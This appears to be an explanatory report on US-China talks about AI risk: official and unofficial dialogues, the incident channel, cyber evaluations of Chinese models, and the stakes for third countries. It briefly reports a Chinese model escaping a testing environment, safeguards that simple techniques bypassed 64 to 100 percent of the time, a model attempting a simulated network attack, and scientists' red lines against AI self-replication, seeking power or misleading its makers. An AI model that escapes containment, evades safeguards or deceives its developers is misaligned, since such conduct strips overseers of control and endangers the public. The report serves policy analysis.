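# US-China Dialogue on AI and the Risks to Other Countries

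## Why would talks between the United States and China on AI matter to other countries?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and both have nuclear weapons. They compete for the lead in AI while also holding talks about its dangers. In official dialogue (Track 1), officials speak for their governments. Unofficial dialogue takes place between scholars, scientists, company staff or former officials (Track 2, or Track 1.5 if serving officials attend). R. David Edelman had spent seven years in one unofficial dialogue on AI and national security when he appeared on *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast episode from Brookings, a Washington research institute. The two governments took up the subject again in 2026. Days before their presidents met in Washington in September, Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026)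 reported that the two sides would seek a way to tell each other about shared concerns. Talks on AI were due to follow in November.

Most countries take no part in these talks. A third country is any state other than the United States and China that is affected by their decisions on AI. By late 2026, that includes nearly every state with a bank, a power grid or a nuclear-armed neighbour.

### The dangers under discussion

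Concern about catastrophic risks to humanity put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). These risks include accidents, misuse and war, which have different causes.

Accidents concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which means that a person gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, and the model then takes many steps without asking. An accident happens when those steps cause unintended harm. In the extreme case, called loss of control, the people responsible can no longer stop or correct the system. Developers guard against both by testing new models on isolated computers, but this does not always work. In a letter to the US Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic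 congressman, wrote that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had escaped a testing environment in August. One escape from a test is not a catastrophe, and Khanna was complaining that the department no longer published some of its results on Chinese models. But American officials do not treat accidents as a problem only with Chinese models. NIST, the US standards agency, has issued practices for "incident readiness and response" in the training and evaluation of "super intelligence" (SI), which suggests that it thinks such incidents are possible. SI has been the Trump administration's preferred name for AI since 2026, while Chinese texts still use "AI".

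In cases of misuse, the model does what its user asks, but the user is a criminal or a terrorist. Much of the recent evidence concerns hacking. An attacker has to find a flaw in software, write code that takes advantage of it, and then move from machine to machine inside the victim's network. In July 2026, two government institutes, UK AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, tested how much of this the model Kimi K3 could do alone. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, averaged 28.5 steps. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result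 applies to small, poorly protected systems and is weak evidence about well-guarded ones. Kimi K3's safeguards, which are supposed to make it refuse harmful requests, did not stop it from attempting the attack.

Safeguards matter even less once a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and alter them. A company that serves a closed model over the internet can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a download. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examines an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, an American company whose closed models compete with Zhipu's free ones, which is a reason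 to treat their findings with some care. However, the US government's testers also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix security holes.

AI misuse has reportedly already harmed banks and their customers in South Korea, which has no part in the US-China talks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes break-ins at several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The committees' Republican chairs, who want American firms to stop depending on Chinese models, rely on public reports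 for this episode. Biological weapons are the other common worry about misuse, but there is less public evidence about them. CAISI (2026), the American institute in the Kimi K3 test, found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison, though getting answers to such questions is still far from having a weapon.

Military AI means any AI that armed forces use, from intelligence analysis and planning to weapons that select targets. It can be dangerous even when the software works much as its makers intended. Suppose a radar near a disputed border picks up several fast objects. One program classifies them as missiles, another infers their likely targets, and a third ranks the possible replies. An officer then sees a recommendation with a confidence figure beside it and has four minutes to act. Every step saves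 time, which is why the army bought the system, but this also removes the pause in which somebody might have telephoned the other side. If the programs learned from exercises and past wars, they may go wrong in a situation that has never occurred before, and an officer under pressure is apt to trust them. A rival that sees its opponent deciding faster also has a reason to speed up.

The usual remedy is human control, the requirement that a person make or approve a decision, above all one to use force or nuclear weapons. This offers less protection than it seems to if the person has only seconds to decide and no information except the program's output. The stakes are highest in nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, computers and communication links a state uses to detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons.

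### Why these two states

Other countries have capable AI companies, such as Mistral in France, but none of them leads the field. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated that every frontier model from 2023 on had come from the United States and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average.

The US-China dispute over chips also involves other countries. Frontier models need large numbers of advanced chips. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that American-led export controls, which are government limits on selling goods or services abroad, have kept the best chips and the machines that make them out of China. Some chips seem to arrive anyway. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Both powers are also trying to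 sign up AI partners, and CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as a growing focus of those efforts.

The United States and China also have the two largest military budgets in the world, and both sell arms. When either of them builds AI into a drone or an air-defence system for export, the buyer inherits the designer's choices about how much a human operator decides. China is Pakistan's main arms supplier, and the United States arms Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

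Geography also gives other countries a stake in these talks. The United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Russia are all nuclear-armed and have forces near one another in Asia. China borders four of the others, and American forces in Japan and South Korea are within reach of North Korean missiles. The only other nuclear-armed states are Britain, France and Israel. A false alarm between two of the six could quickly concern a third, and several states without nuclear weapons lie between them.

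### The gap between their best models

The size of the gap between the two countries in AI affects what talks could achieve, and published estimates of it vary. CAISI, which tests Chinese models for the US government, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). By July it had tested GLM-5.2, released in June, and found it roughly level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of six months. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only four months older. Khanna acknowledges in his letter that the gap may be as short as three to six months.

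By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave Stanford's figure for the gap as 2.7 percent, and reported private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

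Much of this disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. Some estimates give the months a follower takes to reach a mark the leader has already passed, while others give the percentage difference between two scores on the same day. When models improve quickly and tests have a maximum score, half a year of progress may amount to a few points. CAISI's April comparison also covered only publicly released models. By then Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it gave only to selected defenders because of its skill at hacking, so a comparison of public models probably understates the American lead.

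About half a year is a fair estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones in 2026, but whether it holds for hacking is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee rejects the assumption that Chinese models remain safely six months behind in hacking, because GLM-5.3 reached a level comparable to Mythos Preview so soon. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models of any nationality have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The Associated Press quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile".

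If an American company holds back a dangerous capability, a free Chinese version may appear within the year. That is roughly what happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic limited its release, which gave defenders time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but GLM-5.3 arrived within five months of the announcement. Restraint by one side may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only months. A government in Seoul or Jakarta that wants a longer delay needs both sides to hold back, and this is the plainest reason for it to want the two to talk. The House committee draws a different lesson from much the same facts. It recommends building American alternatives to Chinese models and penalizing developers who illicitly copy American ones.

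### Talking, acting and making others safer

Arguments about US-China dialogue often treat three questions as one: whether the two powers talk, whether talking changes what they do, and whether that change makes a third country safer. The two powers could talk without changing what they do, or make changes that leave a third country no safer.

The United States and China already talk about AI. By November 2026, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) had discussed both a formal bilateral dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents. The two governments agreed in September to set up the incident channel as a confidence-building measure, which is a step that lowers the chance of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. The channel is a modest step. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that presidents Donald Trump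 and Xi Jinping finished their September summit without a formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced the plan for the channel before the leaders met.

It is much less clear that talks will change conduct. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-November, public statements still had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Governments may also want talks for reasons that have little to do with restraint. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value them for insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Supporters of dialogue can argue that knowing a rival better prevents mistakes, but Beijing can learn from the same meetings, which will concern those who distrust dialogue. Any promise beyond exchanging warnings also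 needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other keeps the agreement. This is harder for AI than for missiles, because satellites can count silos, but a model is a file whose copies look like any other data. Conduct can also change without talks, as it did when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview.

Even if talks change how the United States and China behave, they may not help other countries. If Beijing used the incident channel to warn Washington within the hour that a model had escaped its developer's control, the channel would not oblige either government to tell a third. If both promised to keep nuclear launch under human control and kept the promise, war between them would become somewhat less likely. That would benefit Japan, which such a war could easily draw in, but the promise would not bind India, Pakistan or North Korea. Some agreements could leave other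 countries worse off, for instance if the two powers moved their competition onto those countries' territory. A promise about nuclear launch would not have protected the South Korean banks, though a rule on what a developer must test before releasing a model's weights might have helped them if it had been in force before the weights were downloaded.

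## What have the two governments said and agreed on AI so far?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed little in writing about AI, and nothing legally binding. After most of their meetings, each government published its own account, and the two accounts rarely match. The differences matter because a promise that appears in only one government's account is unlikely to change what the other government does.

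### San Francisco and Geneva, 2023 and 2024

On 15 November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met south of San Francisco and agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. Two weeks earlier, both countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 states and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm.

After the summit, the White House said the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through talks between the governments. The Chinese account listed a government dialogue on AI among new or revived channels, including one on illegal drugs and another between the two militaries, but gave it no specific purpose. The Chinese account therefore left room for complaints about export controls in the talks, which the American account had described as being about safety.

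Each government brought its own version to their meeting in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, which included officials from the Commerce Department, the agency that runs the chip controls. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team, which included officials from the ministries and regulators in charge of science, industry, economic planning and the internet. The officials on both teams knew the subject, but none held cabinet rank.

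The two governments issued no joint statement after the meeting. The American side called it candid and constructive. It said the two sides had discussed each country's approach to AI safety and risk, and that the United States had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said that it had protested sternly against American restrictions on China's AI industry and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. On the day of the meeting, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors.

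Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed a second round with Wang Yi in Beijing in August 2024, but it never took place, and Biden left office in January 2025. Neither government fully explained why. Most likely, the Americans wanted a technical conversation about risk, the Chinese saw little use in one while the chip controls remained, and the American election made it easy for both sides to wait. Biden and Xi did make one more statement on AI at their own meeting in Lima in November 2024, on keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it did not revive the Geneva group.

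### Two resolutions at the United Nations

While the bilateral talks stalled, the United States and China each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and co-sponsored the other's. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither is binding.

The American text, adopted on 21 March 2024, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and called on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. It had more than 120 co-sponsors. China's text, adopted on 1 July, concerned capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computing power they need to use AI. It had more than 140 co-sponsors. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase Beijing can readily use against American export controls.

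The two texts show that Washington and Beijing could accept each other's language when doing so required nothing of them. Both leave out military AI, and neither provides money or a way to monitor anyone. But other governments helped negotiate and adopt them, which was not true of the bilateral texts, so a ministry in Bangladesh or Laos could at least cite them to the sponsors.

The United States later lost interest in working through the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. A month later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

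### The gap of 2025

The two governments held no official dialogue on AI in 2025. They raised tariffs on each other to more than 100 percent in the spring and spent much of the rest of the year lowering them. In July they published rival AI plans within three days of each other. The American plan focused on winning the AI race and countering Chinese influence in international bodies, while the Chinese plan came with a proposal for a new world organisation on AI cooperation.

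In May 2025, at trade talks in Geneva, the two governments set up a standing mechanism for economic consultations that shaped their later talks on AI. It was led by Vice Premier He Lifeng for China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the United States. Their job was to keep a trade war from escalating, and did not include AI. By the end of October they had reached a truce, which Trump and Xi confirmed in Busan, South Korea. According to the Chinese account of that meeting, Xi named AI among several fields in which the two countries had good prospects for cooperation.

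The same truce led to the summit calendar of 2026. *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Bessent said the leaders might meet as many as four times as both sides tried to maintain the truce. "We're always going to be rivals," Bessent said, and asked whether there were things the two could do together. When AI returned as a topic, trade officials had already drawn up the schedule of meetings to which it was added.

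### Beijing and New York, 2026

The firmest results of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 concerned trade. They included a Board of Trade, a joint body that has since worked on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The results on AI are less clear. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Beijing and Washington meetings together produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. Only the Washington meeting produced a specific commitment of that kind.

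Over the summer Bessent, who would soon lead the American side on AI, spoke about it mainly as a contest. In June he said the biggest danger was that China might overtake the United States, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In early September, less than two weeks before meeting He Lifeng, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Some of this was surely meant for an American audience, but it still suggests that Bessent came to the talks aiming to manage a race, not stop it.

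He and Bessent met on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, and Greer also attended. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the talks had been successful and that the two sides would meet again, but gave no further details, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the report by China's state news agency Xinhua, also gives little detail. It has AI in the headline but covers it only in the last sentence, after several on trade.

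Four days later He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, called the New York session the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", which had reached its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry was placing AI inside the trade talks, alongside that week's other items: tariff cuts, the trade and investment councils and an extension of the truce. It was not denying that the two governments had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

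At the talks, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The proposal became known only later in the week.

### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. That morning, Trump wrote in a post that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reproduced the post.

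Xi's own remarks hardly support that. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) quoted Xi as saying that both countries had "the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep its development under human control. The newspaper took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. It also said that day was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. But Xi proposed no particular rule, and a general wish for human control doesn't commit either government to changing any policy. Trump may have been partly right about their agreement but overstated it.

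The written results followed late that Friday night in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. Within hours, Xinhua published China's version, *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin of a few sentences. The two texts cover the same ground in almost the same order, so officials probably agreed on the substance beforehand and let each government choose its own wording.

| Point | White House | Xinhua |
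|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | Next exchange by November 2026 | Next round in November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
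| Term for the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Nothing on terms |

The two governments agree that they will discuss AI's risks and benefits and have a communication line for incidents. A commitment to "exchange views" is one of the weakest that diplomats can make, because it requires officials only to meet and talk, not to change how AI systems are tested or released. Neither text contains a limit on any system, a promise to share information about particular models, or a list of who will take part.

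The difference in wording could cause trouble over timing. A meeting in October would have met a deadline of "by November", and a conversation between the presidents at their next summit might also meet it. The Chinese wording uses "in November" and the word "round", which suggests a session like the one held in New York, with delegations and an agenda. Under that wording, it is harder to count a few minutes of talk at a summit as the promised meeting.

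The dispute over names shows how differently two governments can report the same conversation. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's bulletin contains no such claim. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that on the Saturday China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words and respects it. The reply was courteous but did not adopt the term. Three days later, Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new name, according to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026).

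Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at nearly everything. A Chinese official who reads "SI incident" in that sense might expect a call only about something extraordinary, while an American official might have in mind any serious failure of a current model. A shared definition would resolve this, but the White House did not say what would count as an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

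Both governments then explained the deal to their own audiences. In Beijing, officials called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). In Washington, Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that the American government had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. At least for now, this rules out the hope that a bilateral understanding might grow into rules in which other countries have a say.

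### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech at the National Committee on US-China Relations' gala dinner in New York. According to the prepared text released by the Treasury, he said the United States had, at Trump's direction, begun a new dialogue with China on superintelligence to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In a passage quoted in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

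This goes further than the September texts, which mention neither testing nor human judgment. But the exchange of best practices is still only expected. Each government would describe what it considers good testing, and the other government or its companies would be free to follow or ignore the advice.

The incident channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). If "its" refers to the nation giving the warning, each government would have to report on its own country's systems, which is more demanding than passing on news of somebody else's. Accounts differ on how far the work had progressed. The Straits Times reports that the two sides had already agreed on the channel, Newsroom America lists it among the things they expected to do, and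 *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says they were setting it up. In none of these accounts did Bessent describe a channel that was already working.

Bessent told the audience that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, and that their interests would not always coincide. The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* noted that he did not commit to limiting the speed of development. It also reported that in a CBS interview released two days before the speech, Trump said he did not mind guardrails but did not want rules that would put the United States far behind China, which in his view had no such restrictions. He was wrong about China, which since 2023 has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to assess their security and register them with the authorities, though much of that system is about political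 content.

AI was a small part of the evening. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) presents the address as a speech on trade, in which Bessent argued that Americans had come to rely too much on imports and China too much on foreign buyers. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said at the same dinner that cooperation "may not resolve every challenge", but "none can be resolved without it".

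### Shenzhen and the missing round

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. Three days before the meeting, the United States announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

Xi's position had barely changed since September. In the Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), he called for more communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump, in the same account, wanted more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The account thus used a different term for the technology for each president, two months after the White House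 had reported an agreement to use the same one.

Trump described the conversation in stronger terms to NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which relayed the interview, he said that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress SI and would not allow it.

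These three statements are compatible, because a president can favour a few basic precautions, reject anything he regards as strong regulation and have no objection to a call for human control, as long as nobody says what the precautions are. The "agreement" on guardrails means little for the same reason, and also because it rests on Trump's word alone. The Chinese account doesn't mention guardrails, and its only joint undertaking is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump has so far changed only his tone since September, when he wanted AI left exactly as it was.

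There is no public sign that the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. Reports from Shenzhen mention only the leaders' exchange on AI. China's commerce ministry, which had announced the AI dialogue in September, said on 19 November that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would soon follow. The ministry has not announced a second session on AI, which suggests, but does not prove, that there wasn't one. Officials could have met privately or discussed AI on the sidelines of the summit. If they did neither, the White House can still argue that the presidents' conversation counted as an exchange "by November", but the "round" that China promised is late.

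Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami. Nobody has announced a session on AI for that meeting. The United States has asked the G20 to leave AI alone, so a commitment by the whole group would be a surprise. The two leaders could still use their own meeting to name a date for the next round or say who will answer the incident channel. Other governments would learn more from either than from another general statement. The two leaders also face a trade deadline, because the truce expires on 10 January 2027.

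### Why economic officials lead the talks, and what follows from it

Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 dialogue in Geneva. In 2026 the US Treasury, under Scott Bessent, and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng run it, and the commerce ministry is the main source of public statements from Beijing. No law or treaty required the change. Bessent and He Lifeng already had a working mechanism for talks and their leaders' trust, and they were given AI as well.

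The main advantage of talks between Bessent and He is their access to the two presidents. Bessent travelled to Shenzhen with Trump, and Xi has entrusted He with the economic relationship with Washington. An idea they both accept can reach both presidents quickly. For example, the Americans raised the incident channel on a Sunday, and it was in the White House's summary of the state visit by the following Friday night. The Geneva delegation had more specialists, but the first session took place six months after the summit that ordered the talks, and nobody with enough authority pushed for another.

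Economic officials also have reasons to keep meeting when relations are bad, because tariffs and soybean purchases need constant attention whatever happens on AI. The presidents still met three days after the new chip limits of 16 November. The dialogue under Biden covered only AI, so officials had no other business that required them to keep meeting.

The drawback of discussing AI alongside tariffs and chips is that either side can use it as leverage. If the truce lapses in January and Washington tightens chip controls again, Beijing could cancel the next round of economic consultations, and the AI dialogue with it, even if neither government had changed its mind about the danger of a runaway model. China has done this with other talks. It suspended climate talks and cancelled several military ones in August 2022, and broke off nuclear arms control talks in July 2024, each time in protest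 over American dealings with Taiwan. Chinese negotiators might also offer progress on AI safety in return for better chips, or the Americans might soften a safety request to protect a farm deal. There is no evidence that either has happened. But Chinese officials were already raising chip restrictions at the Geneva meeting in 2024, before trade negotiators were involved, so the temptation to link the issues does not depend on who leads the talks.

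The armed forces have little visible part in the process. No report of the New York session lists a defence official among those present, and the September texts do not mention military AI. Unlike the two UN resolutions, the texts do not exclude it either, so it is unclear whether an "incident" could involve a weapon or a military network. CBS News reported that military talks between the two countries were continuing alongside the AI channel. Keeping the talks separate may be sensible if the two groups of officials share information. Otherwise, the officials who have to interpret an alarming signal during a crisis at sea might never have met those who negotiated the communication line for explaining it.

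The Treasury's technical knowledge is a smaller worry. It does not test frontier models, but it can bring in people who do, such as staff from the Commerce Department's CAISI. A list of participants for the next round would show whether it has.

| Date | Forum | Commitment on AI | Known follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Nov 2023 | Biden-Xi summit near San Francisco | Hold talks between the governments | Geneva meeting six months later |
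| 21 Mar and 1 Jul 2024 | UN General Assembly | Two non-binding resolutions, on trustworthy AI and on capacity-building | UN panel and global dialogue in 2025; US opposition to central control by international bodies |
| 14 May 2024 | Official dialogue in Geneva | None beyond an exchange of views | No second round |
| 2025 | No official dialogue on AI | None | Trade mechanism that later took on AI |
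| May 2026 | Trump-Xi summit in Beijing | No specific commitment; press credits it, jointly with Washington, with better communication on AI risks | New York talks in September |
| 20 Sep 2026 | Trade consultations in New York | Meet again | Washington texts five days later |
| 23–25 Sep 2026 | Xi's state visit to Washington | Regular dialogue; incident channel | No separate November round reported; no public sign that the channel is working |
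| 10 Nov 2026 | Bessent's speech in New York | Expected exchange of practices on testing and human judgment | None reported |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Trump-Xi summit in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", on Trump's account only | Leaders expected to meet in Miami in mid-December |

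## What have unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts achieved?

Scholars, scientists and former officials from both countries kept meeting while official dialogue on AI lapsed between May 2024 and September 2026. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counts 12 series of unofficial talks between China and the West, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. These talks have produced glossaries, a list of "red lines" for AI developers and draft standards for testing military AI. It is much harder to tell whether they have changed what either government does, because most are private and the people who vouch for them usually run them.

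### How the talks are meant to work

Experts in unofficial talks can suggest ideas without committing their governments. When an official suggests an idea in a negotiation, it is close to an offer, and withdrawing it later has consequences. Edelman, who took part in one such dialogue, told the Brookings podcast that using outside experts gives governments "total deniability". He also said that serving officials rarely have time to discuss one problem for a hundred hours, so they rely on outsiders to do that work and bring them the results.

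The experts report back to officials informally. In May 2024 an unofficial group met in Thailand to discuss military AI. The Americans went over their plans with Pentagon officials beforehand and expected to meet them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). One of them, a former senior official, described briefing old colleagues over a beer and hoped the Chinese participants did the same.

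Governments also use these meetings to test their own ideas. After China cancelled military talks in August 2022, the Biden administration used unofficial dialogues to suggest what renewed talks might cover and how senior the participants should be, then negotiated the details through official channels, according to Sarah Beran in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Beran was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council when the talks were cancelled. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume them. Her account is good evidence that the method can work, because she was one of the officials who used it. But the example concerns military communication rather than AI, and the ideas started inside the government.

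### Definitions and scenarios

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. The South China Morning Post reported that its first leaders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. The teams have met in neutral countries with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

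Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explained why in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). If one side thinks the other doesn't understand how AI can go wrong, it will expect the other to deploy unsafe weapons early, and will be tempted to cut corners itself. A memo showing that the other side does understand weakens that temptation. The reassurance is only partial, because the scholars who write the memos are not the people who buy the weapons.

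The teams also worked through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who wrote many of them, took care not to reveal which country's weapon had caused the accident. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The group that met in Thailand, part of a separate series of talks, used a similar exercise in which a faulty algorithm caused one invented country's weapon to kill another's pilot. The players quickly saw that, with tensions as high as those between the United States and China, nobody would believe the algorithm was to blame.

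That group had begun with general principles and moved on to testing standards and rules for investigating weapon accidents. The rules were meant to assure the other country that investigators would find the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed. There is no public sign that either military has adopted them.

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue's main written product is a pair of glossaries. Brookings (2024) published the American definitions in August 2024 and has since added ten more terms, the latest in January 2026. The Chinese team published its own list, beginning with Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Readers can compare how each side defines a term, but the teams have not agreed on common definitions. At a round in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and then each defined nine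 of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

Some of the American definitions are quite exact. A "catastrophic" risk is one that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. The break-ins at South Korean banks fell far short of that threshold, but a disaster confined to one small country could qualify. Officials still have to decide what counts as an incident for the new channel, and they could start from these unofficial definitions.

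### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists, mainly to discuss extreme risks. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua, started the series in 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. There have been five meetings.

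| Meeting | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | A call for global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | How to enforce the red lines |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people or escape their control |
| London, April 2026 | AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse |

In Beijing the scientists proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. The Venice statement, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, added that developers should have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines. It also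 suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

No government has to follow any of this, and AI has come closer to crossing the lines since 2024. Kimi K3 once completed an attack on a simulated network, which is an early sign of the kind of ability the scientists wanted developers to prevent.

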